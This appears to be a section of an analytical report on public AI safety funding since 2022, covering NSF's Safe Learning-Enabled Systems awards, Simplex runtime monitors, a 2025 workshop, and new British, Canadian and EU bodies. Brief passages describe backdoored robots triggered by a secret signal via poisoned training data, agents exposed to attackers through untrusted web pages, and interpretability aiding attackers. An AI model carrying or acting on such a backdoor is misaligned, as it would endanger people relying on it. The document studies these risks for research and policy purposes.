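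The other team reused more of its earlier work. Naira Hovakimyan at the University of Illinois and Xiaofeng Wang at the University of South Carolina had collaborated for years on "Simplex" designs, in which a simple, trustworthy controller can take over from a complicated one. The programme's archive lists an earlier NSF award, CPS-VO's *Engineering Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, under one such design. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) presented another that could handle software and physical failures.

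*DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) proposes "Data-enabled Simplex" for the new programme, with two complete systems side by side, each with its own perception, planning and control. The learned system performs better but is unverified, while the verified system gives up some performance for safety guarantees. A monitor estimates how reliable the learned components are and switches to the verified system when the vehicle nears the edge of a precalculated region. The learned system keeps collecting data while the verified system is in control, so it may recover.

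The capabilities of the backup determine the size of the region. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at speed v, the backup can slow it by a, switching takes τ seconds, and the measured distance ŝ may be too large by up to ε. If the car doesn't speed up during the switch, the learned system can remain in charge as long as

$$\hat{s}-\varepsilon > v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², a switching time of 0.2 seconds and a perception error of up to 5 metres, the backup must take over at 49 metres. If fog increases the possible error to 15 metres, the backup must take over at 59 metres. The monitor therefore needs a reliable estimate of how wrong the car's perception could be, which is hard to get from a neural network. One of the team's papers is about overconfidence in maps that robots build from what they see.

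The team's earlier abstract, in CPS-VO's *Against Coordinated Cyber and Physical Attacks*, covers 2017 to 2020. Wang led that project, and CSL (2017) lists Hovakimyan among the collaborators. The team also promised a simpler, verifiable architecture, methods based on reachability analysis, and tests on drones, but the danger they addressed was an attacker who knows everything about a machine's physical state and may even damage the machine. NSF would have rejected that proposal as out of scope in 2023, when it excluded research on adversaries. The researchers kept the architecture but shifted their focus from attackers to unforeseen conditions and unreliable learning.

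The project is partly relabelled older work and partly new research. In the University of Illinois's account of it, Tucker connects the project to Hovakimyan's established method of adaptive control, but also describes new work on measuring uncertainty in robot perception. A reviewer could reasonably have seen the team's long record as a reason to fund it.

The strongest sign that applicants followed the call is in a second-round abstract for Vamvoudakis's project at Georgia Tech. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* repeats a 31-word sentence from the call, changing only "high-stakes" to "complex". Its opening also closely follows the call's. The abstract is therefore poor evidence of how the researchers think about safety, although their research may be just as good as that of applicants who used their own wording.

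These comparisons cover only three projects, chosen because their texts were easy to compare. They suggest that the call affected how researchers described the danger more than it affected their methods.

### Did the projects bear on advanced AI?

After the first awards, alignment researchers disagreed about whether public funding had shifted. An online overview of alignment research said that only one of the people NSF had funded, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was doing work relevant to AGI. A commenter objected that most of the abstracts seemed potentially relevant and that the line between AGI safety and near-term safety is disputed.

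Li's project shows how hard it is to draw that line. The main example in *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) is a driverless car. A model trained on road scenes labels an unfamiliar object a billboard with 95% confidence and treats it as safe to drive past. Li and Zhu then discuss language models that also process images. A language model can be just as confidently wrong about something unlike its training data, so the same research may help with both. But recognising unfamiliar data doesn't reveal whether a system is pursuing the right goal.

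The commenter also argued that Open Philanthropy's staff took part in the evaluation and wouldn't have picked many irrelevant projects. This argument is weak because NSF's call allowed the donors only to observe the evaluation. The money came from a fund for risks from advanced AI, but NSF judged proposals by its usual criteria and by the quality of their safety and validation plans.

The first-round awards went mostly to projects on physical machines, whose failures engineers can specify precisely. That was reasonable for a programme on safe machines, but it left most of the problem of open-ended specifications to the two projects on generative AI.

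### The 2025 workshop

NSF held a meeting at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 for its grant recipients and other AI researchers. The organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing because few of the recipients came from those fields. Some participants, including Claire Tomlin and Jaime Fisac, had long worked on safe control with public money.

The participants couldn't agree on one definition of safety. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, group the proposals into three kinds:

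| Safety with respect to | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system's state | Avoiding forbidden conditions | A drone doesn't hit the ceiling |
| Adversaries | Resisting deliberate interference | Small changes to an image don't mislead a network |
| People | Explaining its behaviour and its limits | A model reaches a correct answer for the right reasons |

Only the first kind resembles the safe sets of control engineering. The participants did agree that the harm depends on the context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could be dangerous in the home of someone who needs assistance. A fleet of cars that share a fault also does more harm than one bad driver.

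One working group was devoted to attacks, which NSF had excluded from the programme. Alur and colleagues were especially concerned about poisoned training data, because an attacker could use it to make a robot misbehave when it receives a secret signal. They also wanted research on groups of AI agents, including agents that negotiate for different users and whose interests may conflict. The move from chatbots to agents made the old exclusion harder to defend, because an agent that reads untrusted web pages is exposed to potential attackers in ordinary use.

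The participants thought much existing research on robustness was too artificial. Researchers often test a vision system by making tiny changes to individual pixels, whereas real systems have to cope with rain, fog and altered objects. Regulators have a related problem. A clinical trial can establish that a fixed medical device works, but developers may retrain an AI system whenever new patient data arrive. The participants wanted statistical methods that would allow this retraining without weakening the evaluation.

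They were interested in interpretability, which NSF had mentioned in its call, but saw that it could also help attackers. If researchers find the part of a model that produces a harmful behaviour, defenders can monitor it, but attackers can also try to trigger it. They also noted that some studies had covered only toy examples.

Alur and colleagues concluded that developers should treat safety as a main design goal from the start, and that progress needs specialists in human-AI interaction, learning theory, large models and formal methods to work together. They argued for public funding on the grounds that safety is hard to sell, so industry gives it a lower priority. This argument is stronger for general theory, which competitors could also use, than for preventing public chatbot failures, which lose a company customers. The workshop's participants also had an interest in making this case,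 since they would have benefited from more public funding.

### What followed in the United States

NSF has archived the page for its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme, and the page lists no successor. Grants from the programme's two rounds continue, but researchers who want to start similar work now have to apply elsewhere.

NSF also replaced the separate call for its cyber-physical systems programme, which had supported much of the earlier research, with a broad computing call from 2025, NSF 25-543. Projects that would have fitted the older programme well still went ahead. CPS-VO's *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a University of Florida project that began in June 2025 and aims to find the assumptions behind a learning system, check them while it runs, and help it recover if they fail. NSF gave Sriram Sankaranarayanan at the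 University of Colorado Boulder $600,000 for a project on verifying cyber-physical systems that began in June 2026.

The records also include work on language models. For example, NSF's *OpenTrustLLM* is a $300,000 award for open tools to evaluate whether such models are trustworthy. Its abstract lists reliability, safety and transparency as concerns. But the money is for building a community around shared software, so counting all of it as safety research would probably overstate safety funding.

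Other agencies continued to fund work on safe autonomous machines. According to Georgia Tech, NASA supported a four-year, $6.7 million project on aircraft that learn and make safe decisions, and Vamvoudakis also took part in it.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked DARPA to lead a programme, with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. Its stated reason was that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. DARPA had justified its Assured Autonomy programme in much the same way in 2017. The plan set priorities but did not include a budget for the 2025 programme.

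For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, while promising to maintain the agency's spending on AI. Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion in January 2026. Even with AI spending maintained, the proposed cut could have hurt safety research, because much of it comes from control engineering and other fields that budget officials may not count as AI.

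Individual laboratories also combine public and private money. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. Its acknowledgements list funders of three laboratories, rather than of the paper itself. They include NSF, the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and DARPA, as well as Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety and the Long-Term Future Fund. These acknowledgements show that researchers no longer had to choose between traditional sponsors and those concerned about advanced AI.

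### New institutions in Britain, Canada and the EU

Public funding shifted more in Britain than in the United States, mostly through new bodies. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Much of the institute's work is testing models, which research councils had not done.

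In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. It invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, with grants of up to £1 million. None of the earlier public programmes described above had focused solely on alignment. But the fund is only partly public. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, which builds the systems that the research is about.

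The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up in 2023 to back ambitious research, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple led the programme, which put into practice the kind of guaranteed safe AI that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed in a paper. Four of these researchers, including Dalrymple, thank the British institute in the paper for hosting the 2023 Bletchley summit, where they discovered how similar their plans were. Safeguarded AI is more closely linked to the older verification research than the Alignment Project is, and its budget is about 75% larger than that of UKRI's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems.

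The research councils stayed involved in the field, but they no longer set the agenda. UKRI is a partner in the Alignment Project and helped the institute run an earlier £8.5 million grants scheme on how society can withstand AI's risks. In 2020 UKRI had built its programme around public trust, but now the institute, a government body with its own technical staff, defined the research problems.

Canada did something similar in November 2024, when it opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, an established research organisation that also manages Canada's national AI strategy, runs part of the institute's research, and the government's National Research Council runs another part. The institute also joined the Alignment Project as a partner.

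In the EU, the new money is tied more closely to regulation. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, offered about €9 million in contracts for help assessing dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. These contracts fund evaluations that the regulator needs, unlike ERC grants, whose topics researchers choose.

### New money, new words and new institutions

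The changes since 2022 can be sorted by what was new about them, although some belong in more than one group.

| Programme | Amount | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million over two years | New money, a quarter of it private, mostly for established methods |
| Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 | New subject and new institution, with public and private money |
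| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | New money and new institution, using ideas from verification |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | New money and new institution |
| European Commission contracts | About €9 million | New money for evaluations that support regulation |
| NSF award to Sankaranarayanan | $600,000 | Established research continuing under a broader call |

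A programme described as "new money" may replace an old one, and budgets rarely show what a government would otherwise have funded. The public figures show that a larger share of funding decisions moved outside the councils' usual competitions, but they don't show that Britain took money from UKRI to pay for the AI Security Institute or ARIA.

It is harder to measure how much existing funding was simply described in new terms. Vamvoudakis's abstract uses the new wording, but the grant came from a new programme. NSF also used "trustworthy" well beyond safety research. When it and its partners funded seven national AI institutes in 2023, an NSF official quoted in Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new national AI research institutes* promised "transformative and trustworthy solutions" from AI research in general. NSF put that investment at $140 million, seven times the budget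 of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and most of the institutes focused on other uses of AI, such as farming, education and climate research.

The safety programmes were all small compared with public spending on AI research. NSF and its donors planned $10 million a year for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, about 1.25% of the nearly $800 million a year that the Federation of American Scientists estimated for NSF's AI research. NSF's own contribution was a little under 1% of that estimate. Canada's C$50 million was about 2% of the C$2.4 billion package for AI in its 2024 budget. The European contracts were worth less than 1% of the roughly €1 billion a year that the Commission said it was investing in AI.

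Alignment researchers instead compared the $20 million programme with worldwide spending on AI safety. One estimate circulating when NSF published its call put that spending at $10 million to $50 million in 2020. By that standard, the programme was a major increase. The estimate presumably left out most of the verification and control research that public funders had supported, since NSF's computing directorate alone may have spent tens of millions of dollars a year on robustness and safety.

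A count of grants could also miss a programme this size. The 11 first-round projects involved 18 university partners, so they may have produced as many as 18 award records. If NSF's computing directorate would otherwise have made 1,000 AI awards in a year, 60 of them on safety, adding 18 would raise the share from 6% to about 7.7%. In samples of 100 awards a year, like those the Federation took, that increase is about half a standard error, so the Federation's method would almost certainly have missed the clearest change in NSF's safety funding since ChatGPT.
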